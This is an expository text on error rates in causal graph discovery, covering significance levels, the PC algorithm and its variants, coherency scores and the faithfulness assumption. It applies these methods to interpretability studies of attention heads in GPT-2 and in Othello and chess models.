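Shaska and Mitra (2025), in *Causal Link Discovery with Unequal Edge Error Tolerance*, turn this into a rule for whole graphs. The user sets a maximum for one error rate, and the method minimizes the other. They derive the best possible procedure, which compares how probable the data are with and without each edge, and show that it clearly outperforms several existing methods with only ten observations. It is too slow for all but small graphs, so they also offer a faster algorithm, ε-CUT. ε-CUT keeps the rate of false edges below the user's limit for any sample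 size if effects are linear and the noise is normal with the same known variance for every variable.

They limit the share of absent edges that the method draws, not the false discovery rate, which is the share of drawn edges that are false. In the example with 100 genes, the method drew only 5% of the absent edges, but 64% of the edges it drew were false.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of α matters for graphs of reasoning. Suppose half of all possible arrows are real, each real arrow has the 2-point effect used above, and every possible arrow is tested once with 600 questions.

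| α | False edges, % of absent arrows | Missing edges, % of real arrows | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 55% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 21% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 12% | 16% |

If both errors are equally bad, 0.10 is the best of these levels and 0.01 is the worst. Even if a false edge were five times as bad as a missing one, 0.05 would be slightly better than 0.01. The best level also depends on the sample size, so no single level suits both FOLIO and a test with 10,000 questions.

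### When almost everything is significant

With enough data, even very small effects become significant. If a wrong hint lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and 4% of answers changed, the drop would usually be significant at the 0.01 level with about 470,000 questions. The effect is real, so the resulting arrow would not be a false edge, but few people would want it in their graph. Corrections for multiple testing don't remove such arrows, because they only guard against chance results.

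Few studies of a model's answers are that large. Inside a model, however, researchers can measure some quantities exactly. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) does this for several small language models, including OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The heads communicate through the residual stream, a list of 768 numbers at each position that every component reads from and adds to.

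For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculates how well what the earlier head writes matches what the later one reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The earlier head writes through the matrix W, the later head reads through the matrix R, and the bars stand for the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). C is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier head writes, and 1 if both use a single shared direction. What a later head reads can determine what it looks for, where it finds it or what it copies. With three possible edges per pair, GPT-2's 9,504 pairs give 28,512 possible edges.

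The theoretical null hypothesis is that the two heads are oriented at random relative to each other. C² then averages exactly 1/768, and Wang derives how much it should vary. The z-score is how many standard deviations a pair's C² lies above or below this average. In GPT-2, 47% of the possible edges have a z-score of at least 2. Another 42% have a z-score of −2 or lower, which means that the heads are less aligned than chance would predict.

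The null distribution is sound. In an untrained model with random weights, only 2% to 3% of pairs fall beyond 2 standard deviations on either side. But training changes nearly every pair, so rejecting "random orientation" mostly shows that the model is trained. A stricter cut-off would not solve this. A Bonferroni correction for 28,512 tests at 0.05 requires a z-score of about 4.6, and among pairs with z-scores above 2, the median is 15 or more in each of the three kinds of connection. At least 23% of all possible edges would still pass.

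### An empirical null distribution

Wang instead compares each pair with other pairs in the same trained model, an approach that the statistician Bradley Efron proposed in 2004. Pairs form a group if they have the same kind of connection and the same number of layers between them. The new score is

z = (C − median of the group) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a pair from the group's median. A few extreme pairs barely affect it, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation if the values are normally distributed. If a group's median is 0.05 and its MAD is 0.01, a pair with C = 0.08 scores 2.0 and a pair with C = 0.12 scores 4.7. Wang converts the scores to p-values with the normal distribution and applies Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.05 to each kind of connection. This leaves 1,051 edges, 3.7% of the possible edges.

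An edge now means that two heads are coupled unusually strongly compared with other pairs in their group. A missing edge no longer implies that two heads are unconnected. At least 12,000 possible edges have a z-score of 2 or more against chance but do not appear in the graph. The share of linked pairs roughly doubles with distance, but pairs at each distance are judged by their own standard, so distant heads need not be more strongly coupled than close ones, and their couplings may only be more uneven.

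The method assumes that most pairs in a group are unremarkable. If half of them had a meaningful connection, those connections would raise the median, which the method treats as normal, and many of them would be missing from the graph. Wang recognises this problem with the embedding, the matrix that turns words into numbers at the start. Because nearly every head reads from it, Wang reports the strength of those connections without selecting edges among them. But 47% of head pairs are also coupled more strongly than expected by chance, and the statistics alone cannot show how many of those couplings matter.

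The 5% false discovery rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. Averaged over the three kinds of connection, the cut-off is about 2.9 robust standard deviations above the median. If unremarkable pairs followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, about 2.5% of them, or some 700 pairs, would exceed the cut-off. That would be enough to account for most of the 1,051 edges. The tests are also dependent, because each head belongs to many pairs. Correcting for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli version would make the cut-offs nearly ten times stricter.

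For pairs of neurons, the theoretical null distribution works much better, because most pairs behave as if their directions were random. Among GPT-2's 623 million neuron pairs, about 14 would have a coupling of at least 0.2 by chance, but Wang finds 140,927. Hardly any of these can be due to chance, although a coupling of 0.2 may be too weak to matter.

The map comes from the weights alone, so its edges show which heads could communicate, not which ones do so on a given text. Wang tests one group of 30 densely linked heads that contains all five of GPT-2's known induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removes 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size spread over the same layers. Fixing the five induction heads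 alone removes 60.8%. This is good evidence that the graph groups heads meaningfully, but the intervention does not test any single edge.

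## How one wrong test spreads through a graph learned from independence tests

When researchers build a graph from interventions, a wrong test adds or removes one arrow. An algorithm that learns a graph from associations also uses each result to decide which tests to run next and which way other arrows point. One wrong result can therefore change edges between variables that were not in the test.

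### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm in 1991 and named it after their first names. It has four steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test whether the two variables on each edge are independent, first on their own, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. As soon as a test fails to reject independence, delete the edge and record the variables held fixed as the pair's separating set.
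3. Find every trio X – Z – Y in which no edge joins X and Y. If Z is not in their separating set, draw X → Z ← Y. Z is then called a collider.
4. Add every further direction that is needed to avoid a new collider or a cycle.

The third step can identify Z as a collider because Z is missing from the separating set of X and Y. If Z were a common cause of X and Y, or a link in a chain between them, X and Y would be associated until the test held Z fixed, so Z would be in the set. If X and Y are instead separate causes of Z, they are independent without holding anything fixed. For the fourth step, suppose the graph has X → Z, an undirected edge between Z and Y, and no edge between X and Y. If Z is not a collider between X and Y, the undirected edge must be Z → Y.

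For data with linear effects and normal noise, the usual test is Fisher's z test. It computes

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − k − 3)

where r is the partial correlation, n the number of observations and k the number of variables held fixed. The edge stays if z is beyond ±1.96 at α = 0.05, or ±2.58 at α = 0.01. A measured correlation of 0.15 in 200 observations gives z = 2.12, so the edge survives at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

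### Four variables and one wrong deletion

Suppose a researcher records four quantities in many runs of a reasoning model: question length, thinking length, the number of mistakes in the chain of thought, and the size of the error in the answer. Suppose also that longer questions cause longer thinking, that longer thinking causes more mistakes and a larger answer error, and that mistakes also increase the answer error.

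If every test is right, PC finds all four edges but leaves them undirected, because their directions can't be determined from these data. Suppose instead that the first test of mistakes against answer error misses a real correlation of 0.15, which happens about two times in three with 200 runs and α = 0.01.

PC deletes the edge between mistakes and answer error and records an empty separating set. Both variables are still joined to thinking length, which is not in that set, so PC makes thinking length a collider. The fourth step then points the last undirected edge away from thinking length.

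| Edge | True direction | All tests right | One wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question length, thinking length | Question → thinking | Undirected | Thinking → question |
| Thinking length, mistakes | Thinking → mistakes | Undirected | Mistakes → thinking |
| Thinking length, answer error | Thinking → answer error | Undirected | Answer error → thinking |
| Mistakes, answer error | Mistakes → answer error | Undirected | No edge |

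One missed association removed an edge and produced three arrows that all point backwards. According to this graph, the error in the answer affects how long the model thought, which affects how long the question was. This mistake is easy to recognize with a language model, but with genes or proteins a similar one might look like a discovery.

### Why a deleted edge does not come back

PC can still remove a false edge after some tests wrongly support it. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of four variables in which two tests, each holding one of the middle variables fixed, wrongly find the two ends dependent. A third test holds both middle variables fixed and finds independence, so PC deletes the edge between the ends and the final graph is correct.

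A real edge disappears if any one of its tests fails to detect the dependence, and there may be hundreds of tests. The tests share the same data, so their errors overlap and the risk grows more slowly than it would with independent tests. But later tests tend to be weaker because they hold more variables fixed. Holding five yes-or-no variables fixed, for example, splits 200 observations into 32 groups of about six. The survey by Averin and colleagues links this loss of power to errors in the graph.

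Averin and colleagues also point out that a missed dependence can both delete an edge and destroy the separating sets that the algorithm needs to find colliders, so the directions of the arrows can be wrong too. They note that the analyst can influence the error rates by choosing the test, the significance level and the sample size, whereas whether the Markov condition and faithfulness hold depends on the process that generated the data.

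Another approach is to run fewer tests. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Don't Test What You Can Deduce*, describe independence tests as highly unstable when there are many variables, and propose a version of PC that deduces some test results from others. This avoids some weak tests, although a result deduced from a wrong one will presumably also be wrong.

### Errors far from their source

Faltenbacher and colleagues show that a wrong arrow can be far from the test that caused it. In their example, six variables, X1 to X6, form a line. Two outside variables are joined to X3, and two others to X6. PC marks X3 and X6 as colliders based on its tests, with arrows into each from its two outside variables.

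The collider at X3 forces the edges between X3 and X6 to point right, and the collider at X6 forces the same edges to point left. No graph satisfies both, so PC can mark these edges as conflicting. The edges on the other side of X3 show no conflict, and PC draws X3 → X2 → X1. But these two arrows follow from the collider at X3, so if that collider is the mistake, they may also be wrong, though the graph doesn't mark them as doubtful.

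Deleting the conflicting edges is therefore not enough. Many programs don't report the conflict and instead keep the first direction, overwrite it with the last, or use the result with the more convincing p-value. Ranking by p-value has a weak basis when the tests found independence, because if two variables really are independent, a p-value of 0.9 is no more likely than one of 0.3.

### When the order of the variables changes the graph

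PC can also return different graphs from the same data if the columns are in a different order. Deleting an edge changes which variables count as neighbours, and so which sets later tests can hold fixed. When several sets would separate a pair, PC records the first one it tries.

Diego Colombo and Marloes Maathuis addressed the first problem in 2014 with a version now known as PC-stable. It finishes all tests with a given number of variables held fixed before it updates the lists of neighbours. The set of edges no longer depends on the order of the variables, but PC-stable usually needs more tests.

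The second problem appeared when Faltenbacher and colleagues ran PC at α = 0.05 on six variables measured for 392 cars. The tests found fuel economy and engine displacement independent given weight plus any one of acceleration, horsepower or the number of cylinders. PC does not make horsepower a collider if it tries the set with horsepower first, but if it tries either of the other sets first, it draws arrows from fuel economy and displacement into horsepower. The order of the columns can therefore decide whether the graph contains an implausible arrow from fuel economy to horsepower.

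Conservative PC, which Joseph Ramsey, Peter Spirtes and Jiji Zhang introduced in 2006, looks for every set of neighbours that separates the two end variables of a trio. It draws a collider only if the middle variable is in none of these sets, and rules one out only if the variable is in all of them. Otherwise it marks the trio as ambiguous and gives it no direction. Colombo and Maathuis proposed a less strict version that decides by majority.

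In the four-variable example, conservative PC would also test whether mistakes and answer error are independent with thinking length held fixed. The direct effect is weaker than the total association, so this test would probably fail to reject independence too. One separating set would then include thinking length and the other would not, so the algorithm would draw no arrows. This would remove all three wrong directions, but the edge between mistakes and answer error would still be missing.

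### Coherency scores

A researcher working with real data has no true graph to compare the result with. Faltenbacher and colleagues instead check whether the graph agrees with the tests that produced it. Every causal graph implies that certain pairs are independent when certain variables are held fixed, and that all others are dependent. Their total coherency score is

score = 1 − (tests that disagree with the graph) / (all tests run)

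If PC runs 40 tests and three of them disagree with its graph, the score is 0.925. Other versions of the score give less weight to some tests, such as those that hold many variables fixed. Calculating the score needs no new tests and takes less than a second for eight variables. An earlier method, which searches for the graph that best fits all the test results, took up to half an hour with seven variables and often several hours with eight.

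A score below 1 proves that either at least one test result is false or no graph of the kind PC can draw fits the process that generated the data, for example because of a hidden common cause. The final graph may still be right, as in the chain where a third test made up for two wrong ones. The researchers also prove that no method can detect more errors than this score does from the test results and the output graph alone.

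A wrong graph can get a perfect score. The one in the four-variable example scores 1 because every test that PC ran agrees with it. The extra test in conservative PC would reveal the problem. It would probably show that mistakes and answer error are independent when thinking length is held fixed. In the wrong graph, thinking length is a common effect of the two, so holding it fixed would make them dependent. Effects that cancel, or a chain of weak effects, can also produce a wrong graph with a perfect score.

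Faller and Janzing (2026) argue in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* that an extra independence test is unlikely to expose or correct errors if its result follows from other test results in any data. A test is more likely to do so, they argue, if its result follows from the others only if a graph of the assumed kind describes the data.

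The simulations cover 10,400 random graphs with four to nine variables and 1,000 observations each. On average, the score was lower when PC's graph was further from the true one. However, every direct effect was strong, with a size between 0.8 and 1.2 and noise of standard deviation 1, so the simulations contain few of the weak effects that lead to wrong graphs with perfect scores. The score may be a poorer guide in fields where most effects are small.

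The score can help separate small-sample errors from false assumptions. If the assumptions hold, it approaches 1 as the data grow. In one simulation, four variables were arranged in a ring and each neighbouring pair shared a hidden cause, a structure PC cannot represent. The mean score was 0.89 with 50 observations and stayed near 0.85 with 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Faltenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest computing the score on larger and larger parts of a dataset and checking whether it levels off below 1. This check fails when nearly every pair shares a hidden cause, because PC then keeps almost every edge and the graph implies few or no independences that the tests could contradict.

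On the car data, PC found no conflicting directions, but the score was 0.917, which means that about one test in twelve disagreed with the graph. The score was the same whichever way the researchers settled the ambiguity over horsepower, so it could not show which version was better. On a well-known dataset of 11 proteins and lipids in human cells, PC did find conflicts. Keeping the first direction each time gave a score of 0.98, which is high but does not reflect the conflicts. To judge whether a score is low, the researchers suggest simulating data from many random graphs of similar density and comparing their scores with the score from the real data.

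### From attention to a graph over tokens

A group at Intel Labs has applied these algorithms to the inside of AI models. The variables are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a single text, and the associations come from the model's attention. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, information passes between tokens only through attention. Each attention head gives every token a row of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information that token takes from each token in the text. These rows form the attention matrix A. The head's output is AV, where V is a matrix containing one value vector for each token.

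Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, compare this with a linear causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise. Solving such a model gives

X = (I − G)⁻¹ U

where G holds the direct effects, U the noise and I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ contains the total effect of each variable on every other, along all paths. They treat the value vectors as the noise and the attention matrix as the total effects. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is AAᵀ. Partial correlations follow from it, and an algorithm similar to PC, which also allows for hidden common causes, turns them into a graph.

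The assumption that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated is doubtful. The paper derives it from the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about sums becoming normally distributed and does not imply a lack of correlation. Earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens, so some correlation seems likely.

In GPT-style models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, therefore divide each row of A by the weight that the token gives itself, before they calculate the covariance. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over three tokens:

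| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights of token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Weights of token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

After the division, every nonzero weight becomes 1. The correlations are 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.82 between 2 and 3, and 0.58 between 1 and 3. Since 0.71 × 0.82 is 0.58, the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is exactly zero. The algorithm therefore deletes the edge between them and leaves a chain, even though token 3 gives tokens 1 and 2 equal weight. With any number of tokens, a head that weights all earlier tokens equally yields a graph in which each token directly affects only the next. There is no obvious reason why that graph should describe the text.

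Many models also put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. This pattern, known as an attention sink, has little to do with meaning. *C²DLM* (2025), which uses causal concepts to guide the training of a language model, warns that these outliers make attention harder to interpret. If two tokens each give 90% of their attention to the first token and 1% to themselves, the correlation between their attention patterns is almost 1, however they distribute the rest.

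### Sample size and threshold

Fisher's test requires the number of observations, n, but a single attention matrix is not a sample, so n has to be chosen. Running the model again on the same text would not add observations, because it would produce the same matrix. In the derivation, each column of the value matrix acts as one draw of the noise, so the number of columns seems the natural choice for n. Neither paper reports the n it used. With n = 64, a common number of columns for one head, a correlation must exceed 0.32 to be significant at α = 0.01 when the test conditions on no other variables. The cut-off falls to 0.11 with n = 512 and to 0.08 with n = 1,000. The same matrix can therefore give a sparse or a dense graph, depending on the choice of n.

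Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that wrong tests can cause further errors in the graph. They expect these errors to vanish if the model predicts perfectly and the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. But even with a perfect covariance matrix, the test would delete any real edge whose partial correlation is below the cut-off.

The GPT experiments use α = 0.01. An earlier method from the same group treats α more like a search setting. *CLEAR* (Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues, 2022) uses the graph to find which films in a viewer's history led a system to recommend another film, and suggests a higher α if the search finds no explanation. This would be a poor way to control false edges, but it does less harm to the explanations, because the method removes the suspected films from the history and checks whether the recommendation changes. The method does not check the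 graph itself. The paper calls the graph a projection of the model and does not claim that the model learns causal graphs.

The 2023 paper applies the same approach to film reviews to find the smallest set of words behind a positive or negative classification. For reviews of 60 tokens, the explanations contained 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that use attention weights directly. In one negative review, the graph-based method picked out "bad" and "but", while each of the other methods added an irrelevant word, "pizza" or "cinema". These results suggest that the graph is a useful guide for the search, but they don't show that its individual edges are right.

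### What a known token order protects against

Rohekar and colleagues build the GPT graphs one token at a time, in token order. Each new token starts connected to every earlier one, and the algorithm tests only these new edges. In the graph, a later token therefore cannot affect an earlier one, and a wrong test of a later token cannot change the graph of the tokens before it. The method also needs far fewer tests, so it has fewer chances to remove a real edge by mistake.

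Knowing the order of the variables does not prevent false or missing edges. In the four-variable example, knowing that the question comes before the thinking, the chain of thought and the answer would correct the direction of all three arrows. But the arrow from mistakes to answer error would still be missing, so the graph would wrongly imply that the mistakes had no direct effect on the answer.

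If the algorithm wrongly deletes an edge early on, such as one between the second and third tokens, it never tests that edge again, so the edge is missing from every longer version of the graph. The missing edge can also change which sets of tokens later tests hold fixed. Token order does not rule out hidden common causes. The algorithm infers these from the pattern of independencies, so wrong test results can still lead to wrong marks on the edges.

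### The confidence score

A GPT model has several heads in its last layer, and each gives its own graph for the same sequence. To judge how clearly a head represents a causal structure, Rohekar and colleagues compute a score from the p-values of all the tests:

R = H(p-values of at least α) − H(p-values below α)

H is the entropy, which is high when values are spread out and low when they cluster. If two variables are independent, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the first group should be spread out. Real dependences should produce p-values clustered near zero. Suppose the first group has four p-values, one in each quarter of its range, and the second group's values are all in the lowest quarter of its range. The entropies are then 2 bits and 0 bits, and R is 2. If the values in the first group were all just above α, R would be 0.

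The reasoning behind the first term applies to ordinary samples, where chance spreads out the p-values of independent variables. An attention matrix isn't sampled this way. In the example of evenly spread attention, the partial correlation is exactly zero, so the p-value is 1. In a longer sequence, every independence that the chain implies would also have a p-value of 1. A head that encoded a chain perfectly could get a low score because its p-values cluster. The score also depends on α, which divides the p-values into two groups, and on the unstated n, which affects all of them.

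### Othello and chess

Rohekar and colleagues tested whether this score predicts when a model will make an illegal move in a game. One model had learned from about 132,000 Othello games and another from about 2.9 million chess games. Both had seen only the moves of players trying to win, with no information about the board or the rules. The researchers gave the models sequences of random legal moves, 1,000 sequences in most tests, and checked whether the next move each model produced was legal. The Othello model's move was legal 95% of the time on average, and 88% after 15 moves.

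In both games, legal moves were more common when the score was higher. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that when the model makes illegal moves, "it also fails to capture a causal structure". The evidence is a difference in average scores, so many illegal moves could have had high scores and many legal moves low ones.

For Othello, the researchers compared the average score before legal and illegal moves at six sequence lengths from 15 to 30 moves, using four selections of tests.

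| Tests included in the score | Lengths with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| No tokens held fixed | 20 |
| Exactly one token held fixed | 17 |
| Both of these | 17 and 20 |
| All tests needed for the graph | 15 to 22 |

With 24 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the single significant results in the first two rows are weak evidence. The last row is more convincing, although its results are not independent because the shorter sequences are the beginnings of the longer ones. The paper concludes that the full set of tests does better than raw attention, but this again compares a significant result with a non-significant one without testing the difference between them.

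The Othello model has eight heads in its last layer, so 1,000 sequences give 8,000 scores. In a second experiment, the researchers switched off between 10% and 90% of the heads, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring. The model kept more of its ability to make legal moves when they removed the low-scoring heads first. This result is better evidence than the correlation for the claim that the score picks out heads that matter for legal play. But the researchers did not compare the score with a simpler measure, such as how concentrated each head's attention is, so the heads may matter for a reason unrelated to causal structure.

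Othello would allow a more direct test of the learned graphs, because its rules determine which earlier moves made a later one possible. The paper compares a learned graph with the rules for one opening of four moves. In that opening, the second move does not depend on the first, the third depends only on the first, and the fourth depends on the first two. The learned graph has exactly these edges. Repeating the comparison over the 1,000 test sequences would give the rates of false and missing edges and show how much they change with n and α.

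## Effects that cancel or stand in for each other

A variable can have a strong effect that a significance test almost never detects. Birth control pills are the usual example. The pill raises the level of a blood-clotting chemical, which makes thrombosis more likely, but it also prevents pregnancy, which also makes thrombosis more likely. If the two effects were equally strong, women on the pill would get thrombosis exactly as often as other women, and even a huge survey would show no association. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) takes this example from a 1976 paper by Hesslow.

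The faithfulness assumption excludes effects that cancel exactly, but not effects that nearly cancel, which lead to the same mistakes in a finite sample. A distribution is near-unfaithful if a real effect leaves an association too small to detect with the available data. This can happen when the effect is weak or when two strong effects oppose each other.

### Two strong effects that nearly cancel

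Suppose a researcher records how difficult each of many tasks is, how long a model thinks about it, and what score its solution gets. Harder tasks cause longer thinking, longer thinking raises the score, and difficulty itself lowers the score:

thinking = 0.7 × difficulty + noise

score = 0.7 × thinking − 0.45 × difficulty + noise

Each variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so one extra standard deviation of thinking raises the score by 0.7 standard deviations. Difficulty raises the score by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 through thinking and lowers it by 0.45 directly, so the correlation between difficulty and score is 0.49 − 0.45 = 0.04.

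| Pair | Held fixed | True correlation | Chance of detection with 500 tasks, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, thinking | Nothing | 0.70 | Over 99% |
| Thinking, score | Nothing | 0.39 | Over 99% |
| Difficulty, score | Nothing | 0.04 | 15% |
| Difficulty, score | Thinking | −0.35 | Over 99% |

The PC algorithm begins with the tests that hold nothing fixed, so about 85% of the time it deletes the edge between difficulty and score. It then skips the test in the last row, which would almost certainly have kept the edge. The researcher would need about 4,900 tasks at α = 0.05, or about 7,300 at α = 0.01, to detect a correlation of 0.04 with 80% power.

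The deletion also reverses an arrow, as in the earlier four-variable example. PC separated difficulty and score without holding thinking fixed, so it draws an arrow from each of them to thinking. The arrow from difficulty is correct, but the arrow from score should run the other way. According to this graph, making the model think longer would not change its score.

Conservative PC, the more careful version of the algorithm, makes the same mistake. It tests difficulty against score with thinking held fixed and finds a clear association. But two independent causes also become associated when their common effect is held fixed, so the result seems to confirm the wrong arrow.

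With many more tasks, PC would usually keep all three edges and leave them undirected, because any causal order of three fully connected variables fits the data equally well. The graph from the smaller sample is more specific but wrong.

Even approximate cancellation can lead PC to delete the edge. With 500 tasks, PC is more likely to delete the edge than to keep it if the direct effect of difficulty is between about −0.40 and −0.58.

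Knowing the order of the variables removes the problem, as Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) point out for the three-variable case in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. The researcher can then test each possible arrow while holding the other earlier variables fixed. For difficulty and score, the researcher can skip to the test in the last row, which needs only about 64 tasks for 80% power. A researcher who used the order only to direct the edges that PC keeps would still miss the edge between difficulty and score.

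### Why no sample size is always enough

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the example, the direct effect would have to be exactly −0.49. If it could take any value in a range, the probability of that one value is zero. Mathematically, the unfaithful cases have measure zero, just as a line has no area.

This defence supports only pointwise consistency, a weak guarantee that for any particular true distribution, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the sample grows. Researchers cannot use it to work out how large a sample they need, because that depends on the effects they are trying to learn.

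| Direct effect of difficulty | Correlation with score | Tasks needed for 80% power, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0.04 | 4,900 |
| −0.48 | 0.01 | 78,500 |
| −0.489 | 0.001 | 7.8 million |

Uniform consistency is the stronger guarantee that the worst-case probability of a mistake approaches zero as the sample grows. With it, a researcher could in principle name a sample size that keeps the risk of error below, say, 5% for every distribution the assumptions allow, as long as the effect differs from the tested value by some minimum amount. Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman proved in 2003 that no informative procedure has this property under the Markov condition and faithfulness if the order of the variables is unknown, even when there are no hidden common causes.

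The example shows why. Suppose the direct effect is a hair's breadth away from −0.49. The data then look almost exactly like data from a different system, in which difficulty and score are unrelated and both affect thinking:

thinking = 0.7 × difficulty + 0.357 × score + noise

Thinking raises the score by 0.7 in the original system and has no effect on it in this one. For any sample size, some value of the direct effect makes the two systems too similar to tell apart. The faithfulness assumption rules out a direct effect of exactly −0.49 but allows values arbitrarily close to it.

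### Strong faithfulness

A stronger assumption can restore the guarantee. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, assume that every dependence the graph implies has a partial correlation larger than some fixed λ, whichever other variables are controlled for. This excludes the thinking example, whose smallest correlation is 0.04, if λ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.01. Under this assumption, with linear effects and normal noise, algorithms like PC are uniformly consistent without modification. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007) extended the result to graphs whose number of variables grows with the sample size, and allowed λ to shrink as the sample grows.

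Uhler and colleagues asked how often strong faithfulness would hold. They generated random graphs, drew the size of each direct effect evenly from −1 to 1, and calculated every partial correlation. For graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, they report approximately these results:

| λ | Share of near-unfaithful cases | Observations needed to detect a correlation of λ |
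|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 780 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 78,500 |
| 0.001 | 70% | 7.8 million |

We calculated the last column for 80% power at α = 0.05. Even with almost eight million observations, about 70% of these fairly sparse graphs would contain at least one real dependence too weak to detect reliably.

The share is so high because ten variables allow thousands of independence tests, and a single small correlation violates the assumption. PC runs only some of these tests, so a near-unfaithful distribution does not always produce a wrong graph. But the share fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the correlations between directly connected variables, with limited numbers of other variables held fixed.

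The shape of the graph matters too. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds for three shapes, which give these minimum shares for ten variables:

| Shape | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one route between any two variables | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Single ring of edges | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| One cause, eight intermediate variables, one outcome | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 64% |

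In a tree, effects cannot cancel, so correlations are small only if effects are weak. In the last shape, eight routes lead from the cause to the outcome, and they can offset one another in many ways. Making every effect large therefore helps a great deal in trees but hardly at all in the last shape, where small correlations can still mislead a researcher who cares only about strong effects.

These percentages depend on how the researchers chose the effects. Near-unfaithful cases would be more common if more effects were near zero, and rarer if more were near −1 and 1. Nobody knows the right distribution for real systems, so the 70% can't be taken as PC's failure rate in practice, but it does undermine the claim that near-cancellation is a rare coincidence.

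### Weaker assumptions and the answer "no conclusion"

Some cancellations can be detected because they produce contradictory test results. In the pill example, the pill affects thrombosis only through the clotting chemical and pregnancy. If these two effects cancelled, the pill and thrombosis would be independent with nothing held fixed, and also with both the clotting chemical and pregnancy held fixed. No faithful graph with these edges implies both results. Ordinary PC stops at the first result and draws an arrow from thrombosis to pregnancy. Conservative PC finds the contradiction and marks the directions as ambiguous. The thinking example produces no such contradiction, because difficulty also affects the score directly, so the three variables form a triangle.

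The weaker assumption that Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, propose therefore concerns only triangles. It compares the correlation between two directly connected variables with the size of the direct effect:

|partial correlation| ≥ k × |direct effect|

If the third variable is a common effect of the other two, the condition applies whenever that variable is held fixed. Otherwise it applies whenever that variable is not held fixed. The correlation between difficulty and score is 0.04 and the direct effect is 0.45 in size, so the example satisfies the assumption for any k up to about 0.089.

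Strong faithfulness rules out all weak arrows, while the k-triangle version rules out only strong effects that leave disproportionately small correlations. Zhang and Spirtes had considered a similar assumption in 2003 and remarked that many social scientists seem to rely on it unknowingly when they delete variables with non-significant coefficients and interpret the rest causally. This practice makes sense only if a small correlation means a small effect.

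A procedure that works under such a weak assumption must be able to return "no conclusion". Zhang and Spirtes proved in the 2003 paper that under their similar rule, no procedure that always chooses an answer is uniformly consistent. The direction of a strong arrow may depend on evidence from a weak arrow elsewhere in the graph, and that evidence can be arbitrarily weak.

The 2014 procedure treats a deleted edge as only "apparently" absent. Like conservative PC, it marks trios of variables as ambiguous when their tests conflict. It then lists the graphs that remain possible and checks whether each fits the independencies in the data. If any graph fails, it returns "Unknown" for every effect. If they all pass, it estimates the effects whose directions are clear. Its output counts as correct if the estimates are close to the true effects, so it can miss an arrow and still be correct if that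 arrow's effect is small.

The procedure needs more computation than PC and holds more variables fixed at once, which lowers the power of some tests. Its guarantee applies only to sufficiently large samples. With 500 tasks in the thinking example, it would usually still draw the wrong arrow unless the user had chosen a very strict setting for directing edges. Spirtes and Zhang say they do not know whether their assumption is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness, or whether their changes make the results much more accurate in practice.

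*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the guarantee beyond linear effects and normal noise. It does not settle whether the method can allow for hidden common causes.

### Changed answers behind a stable accuracy

Interventions on a language model avoid most of these problems, since the researcher sets the cause directly and knows the order of the text. But opposite changes can still cancel in the average treatment effect. If an edit to the chain of thought turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 20% of answers changed.

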